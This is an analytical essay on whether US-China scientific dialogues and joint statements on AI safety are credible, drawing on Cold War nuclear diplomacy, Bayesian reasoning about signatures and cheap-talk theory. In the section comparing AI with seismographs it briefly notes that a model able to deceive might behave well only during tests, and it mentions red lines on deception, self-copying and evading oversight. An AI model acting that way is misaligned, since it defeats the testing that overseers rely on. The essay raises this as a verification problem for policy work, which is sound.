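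China had not joined any international nuclear arms control agreement when Panofsky arrived. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the test ban treaty in 1996. Zuoyue Wang writes that the dialogue "may also have helped convince the authorities". Wang is right to hedge, because China carried out its last nuclear test two months before it signed the ban and so had less to lose by signing. Still, officials deciding whether China could stop testing would have needed advice from their own weapons scientists, some of whom had by then discussed arms control with Americans.

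Such contacts became fairly common. ISODARCO, a disarmament school founded by Italian Pugwash members, lists people from the National Defense University, the foreign ministry and a nuclear technology institute among the participants in its first arms control seminar in Beijing.

### How two later exchanges ended

Nuclear weapons laboratories in the two countries also dealt with each other directly. The Chinese nuclear physicist Yang Fujia visited Los Alamos in the late 1970s and later arranged for American laboratory and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). What they learned about the tunnels at the Chinese test site helped the United States estimate the power of China's bombs more precisely. In return, the Americans shared their knowledge of how to track nuclear material and monitor arms control agreements.

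The laboratory exchanges ended amid accusations of espionage. In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing design information about America's most advanced nuclear warheads. The report treated contact between scientists as one of the ways China collected secrets.

The two sides had deliberately shared information, and the Americans had used the visits to gather intelligence. That made the exchanges valuable but hard to defend once a real or suspected theft came to light. Joint tests of AI models would have the same weakness, as some Chinese experts already fear.

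The nuclear Track 1.5 dialogue that ran from 2004 to 2019 ended less dramatically. Santoro and Gromoll, both long-time participants, review it in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020). Santoro helped organise the dialogue, and Gromoll worked at the State Department. The US Defense Department paid for almost all of the dialogue, and the two Chinese partner organisations were affiliated with the army and the foreign ministry.

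The Chinese participants arrived at the first meetings of the nuclear dialogue with stilted talking points. After three to five years they began to admit that officials in Beijing were debating certain subjects, and from the late 2000s they regularly disagreed with each other in front of the Americans. The two sides took four or five years to agree on what basic terms meant. To the Chinese, "deterrence" sounded like blackmail, so an American who wanted to strengthen it alarmed them. IDAIS is only three years old and meets about once a year, compared with twice a year for the nuclear dialogue.

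The Chinese army's participation rose and fell regardless of what any scientist wanted. Officers from its missile force did not attend at first. Later they sat silently against the back wall, then moved to the table and presented papers. None came to the last meeting, perhaps because of American sanctions or visa trouble.

The American side suspended the dialogue in 2019 and gave three reasons. China would not move to official talks on the subject despite years of requests, it had been unable to host the meetings due in Beijing in 2018 and 2019, and the participants it sent were less senior than before. After a friendly summit in 2013, many Chinese participants had said they would recommend official talks to their government. If they did, the government ignored them, which suggests that even people with close ties to the army and the foreign ministry had little influence on this question.

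Liu Chong, a Chinese participant in a Track II dialogue on the same subject, gives a different account. He works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the state think tank that cited Bengio's report in 2026. In an article translated in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* (2024), he blames the interruption of talks on Washington's turn to "great power competition". The Track II meetings resumed in Shanghai in March 2024, but he found that earlier points of agreement had weakened. An American scholar now said that the United States could accept China's ability to strike back with a few warheads, but not with dozens or hundreds. That July, China suspended official arms control talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

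### What is different about AI

Guest and colleagues cite the Pugwash conferences as a precedent for talks in which one side is closer to its government than the other. Pugwash is encouraging on that point, because talking to Soviet scientists was worthwhile even though they obeyed their government. But governments owned the nuclear weapons, whereas private companies hold much of the key knowledge about advanced AI.

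Velikhov could get an answer over a weekend because one government controlled the test site, the border and the Academy. For a similar arrangement in AI, an American scientist would need the consent of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which has competitors and no duty to help diplomats. Guest and colleagues expect some institutions to keep their people away from safety dialogues for fear of revealing how to build more powerful systems. A Chinese scientist might need both a company's agreement and the state's permission to travel.

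Company ownership of AI models also limits what a professor can tell foreigners. The people on Panofsky's list had built China's bomb, but Yao did not build DeepSeek's models and may not know what its engineers have seen in their latest tests. Of the Chinese institutions in the AI dialogues, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory is most like the old nuclear institutes.

Soviet physicists had another advantage that Chinese AI scientists may lack. Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov (2024), in *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*, describe how, after Stalin's death, the physicists used the prestige of the bomb to lobby for more contact with foreigners. Chinese AI scientists also have prestige, but their government is tightening controls on travel because it values what they know.

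The harder problem is that AI has no equivalent of the seismograph. An underground explosion shakes the ground whether or not its makers want it to. An instrument 200 kilometres away can record the shaking without revealing anything about the bomb's design, and both sides can check the instrument with an explosion of known size. The scientists' red lines concern things like deception and self-copying, which leave no comparable trace. Heavy electricity use may show that a data centre is busy, but not whether the model inside it would mislead its operators. Testing the model directly requires access that its owner may refuse, and a model that can deceive people might behave well only during tests.

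Experts did not initially agree on seismic measurements either. In 1958, Soviet, American and British experts met in Geneva and agreed on a technical scheme for policing a nuclear test ban, but new data later exposed loopholes in it. Those experts at least knew what they were trying to detect, whereas AI scientists must first agree on what counts as crossing a red line. They must then find a test whose result would convince a government reluctant to believe it.

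## What agreements between scientists are worth

Scientists who meet as private individuals can at least start to define what counts as crossing a red line, and record their progress in a joint statement. Readers usually want more than definitions. They may want to learn what experts believe or what a government would accept. They may also hope the statement will spread ideas in the signatories' own countries, build contacts for a crisis or help prepare for a treaty. Some of these uses require the scientists to be independent, while others require their governments' support.

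| Use | Need for independence | Need for state backing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting what experts believe | High | None |
| Revealing what a government would accept | None; instructions help | High |
| Spreading ideas at home | Some, since colleagues must respect the scientist's judgement | Officials must tolerate the subject and be willing to listen |
| Building contacts for a crisis | Low | The contact must be able to reach someone who can act |
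| Preparing a treaty | High for the technical work | High for everything after it |

### Five uses of a joint statement

In October 2023, the month of the first IDAIS meeting, Guest and colleagues suggested that organisers consider publishing a statement after each dialogue. The statement would show that experts in both countries were worried, and might weaken the belief that if one side adopted safety measures, the other wouldn't match them. An independent scientist can help with the first aim but not much with the second. An American company that fears a Chinese competitor wants to know what that competitor will do, and a worried professor at Tsinghua usually can't say.

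Statements can also change opinion in the signatories' own country. According to the Carnegie Endowment, senior Chinese scientists made AI safety a legitimate policy subject at home by attending the Bletchley summit and signing the 2023 statement on extinction, though economic growth still came first. This effect depends little on whether foreigners trust the signatories, and more on Chinese officials seeing respected colleagues alongside famous scientists.

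Guest and colleagues cite the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists discussed how to work safely with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad adopted recommendations from the conference's summary. But those agencies paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to their grants. AI companies raise their money elsewhere, so it is harder to hold them to a statement by scientists.

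The best argument for building contacts early comes from the Cold War. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes how the United States shared permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Earlier contact between specialists, more than anything they had signed, helped this succeed, and the lack of such contact hindered similar efforts with China and Pakistan.

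*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the Trump–Xi summit in Washington in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement. US officials had announced plans for a hotline for AI incidents before the summit. If it comes into use, scientists won't need to carry urgent messages between the two governments, but officials may still want to consult someone who can judge whether an incident is as bad as the other side claims.

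Treaties need both independence and state backing, at different stages. Tech Policy Press's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings–Tsinghua talks with helping to prepare the official meeting in Geneva in 2024. The two sides arrived with different agendas, so any preparation the experts did was not very effective.

A biosecurity statement from February 2026 is a useful comparison. NTI (2026) issued it jointly with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. The two organisations reaffirmed their shared view that nobody should ever create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. The Chinese association is affiliated with the foreign ministry, according to Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that the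 ministry doesn't object to the ban, but learns less about what Chinese biologists would say if left to themselves. (The ban is also an easy one to accept, since no company sells mirror life.)

Closeness to government thus makes scientists more useful for some purposes and less useful for others. Kraft (2000) named this problem in *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track Two Diplomacy in Southeast Asia*.

### What a signature reveals about Beijing

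Suppose Chinese and Western scientists sign a statement proposing a new red line, and a reader wants to know whether Beijing would back it. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Before seeing any signatures, the reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing would back the red line. The reader then has to estimate how often Chinese scientists would sign proposals that Beijing would back, and how often they would sign ones it would reject.

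Faithful spokesmen sign what their government intends to support. They sign 90% of the 30 proposals that Beijing would back, which is 27, and 10% of the 70 that it would reject, which is 7. Beijing would therefore back 27 of the 34 proposals they sign, or 79%.

The same calculation gives very different results for other kinds of signatory.

| Signatories | Signed, of the 30 that Beijing would back | Signed, of the 70 that it would reject | Chance that Beijing would back a signed proposal |
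|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful spokesmen | 27 (90%) | 7 (10%) | 27/34 = 79% |
| Spokesmen used for propaganda | 27 (90%) | 56 (80%) | 27/83 = 33% |
| Semi-autonomous experts | 24 (80%) | 42 (60%) | 24/66 = 36% |
| Sanctioned channel | 24 (80%) | 28 (40%) | 24/52 = 46% |

Propaganda spokesmen sign almost anything that makes China look responsible, so their signatures raise the estimate by only three points. Semi-autonomous experts sign mainly what they believe, and hold back only when they sense a proposal would get them into trouble. In a sanctioned channel, officials let scientists try out some ideas the government would reject, but stop the ones it strongly dislikes.

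If the Chinese signatories were faithful spokesmen for Beijing, they would be the best possible source on what it will accept. For the same reason, Victor Weisskopf didn't mind that his Soviet colleagues at Pugwash represented their government. Critics who call the Chinese signatories spokesmen usually conclude that their statements are worthless, but that follows only if Beijing uses them for propaganda.

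The reader doesn't know which kind of scientist has signed. Suppose all four kinds seem equally likely. The table then adds up to 235 signed proposals, and Beijing would back 102 of them, or 43%. Only 34 of the 235 come from faithful spokesmen, so signing lowers the chance that the signatories are faithful spokesmen from 25% to 14%. Faithful spokesmen seldom sign anything, so a group that signs one bold statement after another probably isn't made up of them.

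The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. For a demand that would require a large sacrifice from Beijing, such as shutting countries out of world markets when they fail a safety audit, a reader might start with a 5% chance that Beijing would accept it. A faithful spokesman's signature would raise that to 32%, but a semi-autonomous expert's would raise it only to 7%. The boldest parts of the IDAIS statements are therefore weak evidence of Chinese policy unless the scientists were acting on instructions, and the boldness of those parts is a reason to think they weren't.

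Refusals can be informative too. If faithful spokesmen decline to sign, the chance that Beijing would back the proposal drops from 30% to about 5%, compared with 18% if semi-autonomous experts decline. But published statements contain only what everyone accepted, so readers never see which proposals failed.

A long list of signatures is weak evidence that the Chinese academics who signed are independent. If one ministry approved all the Chinese participants' attendance, their signatures may all reflect a single decision.

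### What a signature reveals about the danger

The reader might instead want to know whether the danger is real. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of 100 possible dangers are real, and that an expert who is free to judge signs warnings about 80% of the real ones and 30% of the others. The expert then signs 40 warnings about real dangers and 15 about imaginary ones, so a signed warning raises the reader's estimate that a danger is real from 50% to 73%. Spokesmen sign according to what their government wants. Unless the government has taken good scientific advice, they sign equally often whether or not the danger is real, and the estimate stays at 50%.

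A scientist's signature on an agreement about AI risk is most useful as evidence of the danger when the scientist is independent, and state backing adds nothing to it. That independence also makes the signature weak evidence of Beijing's position. A reader who trusts Andrew Yao's warnings about the danger because he speaks independently of the government can't also treat them as strong evidence of Chinese policy.

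In a memo on promising "signals" from China, MIRI lists warnings by Yao and Zeng Yi alongside official texts. Zeng told the UN Security Council that humans haven't given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that doing so may take decades. If that is his own judgement, it is a reason to worry about superintelligence, but a much weaker reason to expect China to sign a treaty about it.

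Under the sanctioned-channel position, a sincere signature could still mislead. If officials let only the ten most worried of 100 scientists travel, foreigners will meet ten honest people and may conclude that Chinese scientists are generally alarmed. Western organisers can cause the same error by inviting people who already agree with them.

The Chinese signatures also add less to the Western ones than readers might expect from the number of names, because Chinese and Western computer scientists read the same papers and may make the same mistakes. A Chinese scientist could add more by reporting experiments on Chinese models that foreigners have not studied. Anyone could then judge the experiment, and the scientist's relationship with the party would matter much less.

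### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, it binds nobody and it can't be verified. Joint statements are close to cheap talk for the Chinese government, which can enjoy the good publicity and disown the signatories later. The scientists risk more by signing, since they may lose the respect of colleagues abroad if they endorse nonsense.

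Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that cheap talk can be credible but doesn't generally lead people to good outcomes. Its value depends on how far the speaker and the listener want the same thing. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes from an MIT course, says it can convey nothing when one side's gain is the other's loss, or when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is, like a salesman who recommends the expensive model to every customer.

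The salesman is the better comparison for a red line. If Beijing wants American companies to slow down whether or not Chinese companies do, it will encourage scientists to sign either way, and Americans should learn nothing about its plans from the signatures. The two countries' interests are much closer on keeping AI out of terrorists' hands, so even statements that require no sacrifice can be informative on that subject. The listener also has to pay attention, because a speaker who expects to be ignored has no reason to choose the message carefully.

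When interests conflict, costly signals work better. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defined them in a 2023 brief as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or financial price if it doesn't keep its word. The brief describes four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test AI models or a vote in an international body.
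- Sunk costs come at the start, for example when a government builds facilities for testing AI.
- Installment costs come later and continue, as with long-term verification or accounting for the chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time, as when a developer invests in models that are easier to interpret.

To be convincing, a signal must burden someone who doesn't mean it more than someone who does. Accepting inspections meets this condition because they are far worse for a government that plans to cheat. A lavish conference doesn't, however expensive it is, because it costs a sincere government and an insincere one the same.

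Of the several things that could make a joint statement more convincing by this standard, publishing it in Chinese is the easiest. Colleagues, journalists and officials in China can then read what the scientists signed, so the scientists can't easily take one position abroad and another at home. Tsinghua University did this with the London statement. The signatories and their university bear the risk, so publication is better evidence of their sincerity than of the government's.

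Publishing an agreement in Chinese also doesn't settle what its words mean. The AI safety pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024 was published in both Chinese and English. But China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains that before a company can legally launch a model in China, it must file the model with the internet regulator and meet the regulator's standards. A set of sample test questions marketed as a supplement to those standards treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Companies can ignore the pledge with little consequence but can't ignore the regulator, so the standards are better evidence of what Beijing will enforce.

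When people with authority repeat an agreement's points inside China, they commit themselves more strongly, because they create expectations among Chinese companies and officials. A little of this has happened. *China US launch AI dialogue* reports that the state think tank that cited the International AI Safety Report in May 2026 also gave Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how quickly AI is advancing. That is a much weaker commitment than a minister telling companies to respect the red lines.

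*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 government and company documents in their original languages. It excludes international declarations in order to focus on what each country tells its own people. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on concerns such as AI systems that don't give users enough information about how they work. This is reassuring because Chinese technical standards aren't written to win over foreign scientists.

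The comparison has weaknesses. It uses documents collected in April 2024 and relies heavily on an American executive order that President Trump has since rescinded. The researchers judged the degree of overlap by discussion and did not formally measure how often they agreed. One of the two lead authors works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. Most of the overlap concerns fairly ordinary problems such as reliability, and two governments can agree on those while disagreeing about superintelligence.

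Shared test results would be more convincing than either kind of publication. A Chinese laboratory that publishes evidence of dangerous behaviour in a leading Chinese model risks embarrassing a company and perhaps the government. Foreigners with enough computing power can also check the results by repeating the tests, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight.

Letting inspectors in is the hardest signal to fake, as the 1986 seismic agreement showed. For AI, this would require the companies' consent as well as the state's. Anthropic refused to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos, according to Semafor, which cites The New York Times. Anthropic had good security reasons, but American scientists who ask for access to Chinese models should expect their Chinese colleagues to mention the refusal.

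### The case against

*Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024) argues that China routinely exploits cooperation. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, who wrote it, are at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington. Their clearest example is Westinghouse, an American company whose reactor China chose in 2006 for its nuclear energy programme. Over the next decade, they write, organisations tied to the Chinese government stole the company's technical and design data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor.

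They also accuse Beijing of breaking promises. China voted for UN sanctions on North Korea and says it obeys them, but in 2022 the G7, the EU and three other countries asked it, without success, to stop helping banned petroleum products reach North Korea. China has repeatedly made climate pledges while starting construction on a record number of coal plants. They add that Beijing withheld information about COVID-19 in the first weeks of the pandemic, and that the virus probably came from a Chinese laboratory.

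De la Bruyère and Picarsic expect the same with AI. They predict that Beijing will offer to cooperate on safety in return for American technology, then break the agreement and demand more concessions to comply with it. They conclude that "cooperation should be earned, not assumed."

Their examples vary in strength. The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed. China's main climate pledge sets a date for emissions to peak and doesn't forbid new coal plants. The North Korean case is much harder to rebut. A Security Council vote is the kind of public commitment that CSET lists as a costly signal, and if de la Bruyère and Picarsic are right, it didn't bind China in practice. Public promises constrain a government only if someone can penalize it for breaking them.

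A statement by scientists doesn't bind any government, so Beijing can't break it. The danger is that Americans will mistake it for a promise from Beijing and give something in return. The obvious trade would be a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax its export controls in exchange for Chinese commitments on AI safety. Scott Singer favours talks with China but writes in an article for the Carnegie Endowment that Washington should reject any such deal.

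A more direct worry is that technical knowledge could leak. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that official talks with China would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Another Democrat, Andy Kim, was open to the talks, and a Republican, James Lankford, supported them.

Useful knowledge can leak without theft, because methods that make AI safer often make it better at other things. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. Developers can use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests or repeat Communist Party ideology. They could also use a test of a model's hacking ability to train it to hack.

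Even a method that only improved safety could backfire. The United States decided not to give Pakistan permissive action links, which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use, partly because it feared that Pakistan would feel secure enough to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, if AI became safer, an army might use a system that was still too unreliable for the job.

Guest and Williams distinguish spreading know-how from accidentally revealing how advanced a country's AI is. A scientist who mentions which problems a laboratory has stopped working on may reveal that it has solved them. Such disclosures could help a rival find weaknesses, but it isn't clear whether they would make a race more dangerous. Guest and Williams cite one formal model in which more disclosure increases the danger, and a later one in which it does so only if a small lead greatly improves a competitor's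 chance of winning.

The last objection is that Western scientists lend the Chinese government legitimacy. Alex Colville of the China Media Project criticises an opinion article in *Nature* that called China the world leader in AI governance and urged other governments to join its new AI organisation. He argues that economic goals often override safety rules in practice, and cites a Chinese bicycle-sharing company that expanded into self-driving cars and announced plans for 70,000 vehicles by 2027. A co-founder called safety a priority, but within months one of the company's test cars ran over two pedestrians.

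One accident doesn't discredit a country's safety policy, and American self-driving cars have hit people too. Colville is more convincing on the broader point that famous foreigners may make Beijing's promises sound more credible without making Beijing more likely to keep them.

Specific statements carry less of this risk than general praise. The *Nature* article endorsed a government's approach to AI, whereas the IDAIS scientists listed behaviours that no AI system should show and measures that no government has fully adopted. Critics of Beijing can use the IDAIS statements against it, for instance by asking why Chinese models so readily explain how to make anthrax.

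### Topics that rivals can share

Leakage depends on what the scientists discuss, and researchers in three studies have tried to identify safer subjects. Guest and Williams recommend discussing lessons from regulation, possible international institutions, red lines and how an AI catastrophe might happen. RAND also prefers non-technical subjects and thinks the United States could learn from the discussions too, since all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting as of early 2025.

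*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint work in four areas of research might advance dangerous AI everywhere, help one rival catch up with the other, expose national secrets, or give someone the chance to do deliberate damage.

| Area | Why cooperation might be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
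| Verification: checking claims about AI systems or data centres | It usually confirms something the owner has already said | Inspectors learn about a site's security; a partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols: shared rules and good practice | Participants write down what they already know | Governments bend the rules to favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure: shared software or computing power | Some testing software reveals nothing sensitive | A partner uses the computers for harmful work or tampers with the system |
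| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Tests for bias or false statements reveal few secrets | Methods for getting the best performance from a model also improve it; joint testing may require access to the model |

They judge verification and protocols easier than infrastructure and evaluations. For verification, they suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, so that neither side can easily hide one.

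All three studies consider protocols fairly safe, but they disagree about technical work. RAND would mostly avoid it, while Guest and Williams would allow some, including details of how to test whether an AI system could evade human oversight. None measures how often past dialogues leaked anything, so these are informed judgements about risk. Bucknall and colleagues include people with an interest in more dialogue, among them Yoshua Bengio and two members of the Safe AI Forum.

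According to co-authorship data, Americans who write about AI safety have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country since 2017. Compared with those joint papers, a three-day meeting about red lines is a small source of leaks, as long as the participants don't discuss unpublished work.

Unfortunately, discussing the safest subjects also reveals the least about each side's intentions. Two delegations can discuss good practice for years without revealing a secret or giving anything up. Joint testing would reveal much more about both intentions and technology. Verification is the most promising compromise. Scientists can develop verification tools without exchanging much sensitive knowledge, and a government that later lets others use those tools on its own data centres will have signalled its commitment by giving something up.

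Former American officials also told Chow that information flows both ways, and that official talks on AI safety reveal useful things about China's progress. In 2014 the IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, similarly judged unofficial nuclear talks with China worth continuing. The main series ended five years later without leading to official talks, but talks can be worth having for what each side learns, even if they never produce the agreement their organisers wanted.

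### Advice for organisers and readers

When Guest and colleagues wrote their advice for organisers in 2023, there was little experience of AI safety dialogues to draw on. They relied on Pugwash, Asilomar, a series of workshops on AI ethics, handbooks on unofficial diplomacy and their own judgement. Three years later, some of their recommendations can be checked.

They rightly warned that outsiders might see participants as dealing improperly with an adversary, which is roughly what happened to Bernie Sanders's panel. They also urged organisers to seek non-partisan funding, because Pugwash had lost credibility in the United States by taking so much money from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered biased towards communism. Organisers should publish the names of their funders before critics do.

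Their suggestion of shared glossaries has also held up. The one from the Brookings–Tsinghua talks is still in use. The experts updated it in January 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, which calls such work modest but able to survive political disruption.

The advice to be wary of military subjects, for fear that they would make participants think about winning, was probably too cautious. Security experts from Brookings and Tsinghua have discussed little besides military subjects for most of seven years and are still talking. The advice may still be right for computer scientists, who know less about weapons and have more to contribute on other subjects.

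Choosing a venue has become harder. Guest and colleagues favoured neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland. IDAIS has since met twice in China, where its scientists could talk to senior officials. Meetings there also suit researchers from private companies, who may not get permission to leave China. But the state has more control over meetings in China, so organisers should use both kinds of venue and compare who attends and what they sign at each.

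Guest and colleagues also wanted participants to understand how little influence some of their counterparts have, so that nobody feels betrayed when an institution ignores its own scientist. Readers of joint statements should get the same warning, since Beijing's safety scientists had no leading role at the 2024 Geneva talks. Signatories could write in the statement that they do not know whether their governments agree.

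Organisers could make statements much more informative with little effort. They could publish a list of failed proposals without naming who objected, which the Chatham House rule allows. Some participants may still object because colleagues could guess who blocked what, but even publishing only the number of failed proposals would help. Organisers could also disclose which officials attended and whether any official saw a draft. They should release the English and Chinese texts together and have someone check that the numbers match, since they didn't in the London statement.

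How to judge an agreement between scientists depends on whether the reader wants to learn about AI or about the Chinese government. A warning about AI is more credible if there is evidence behind it and its signatories have done relevant experiments. Signs that the government shares the scientists' view include the same demand in Chinese regulations, and money or access that the government would not give if it didn't mean it. The date also matters, because a signature on a statement about loss of control was more surprising in 2023 than in 2026, when Xi Jinping uses similar words himself.

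Santoro argues that unofficial dialogues should work towards official talks and then support them, rather than serve as a sideshow or a substitute. For AI, Chinese and American scientists could provide practical support by designing a test together that each side runs on its own models. If both governments allowed the results to be published, including the embarrassing ones, outsiders would learn more than they could from another signed statement.
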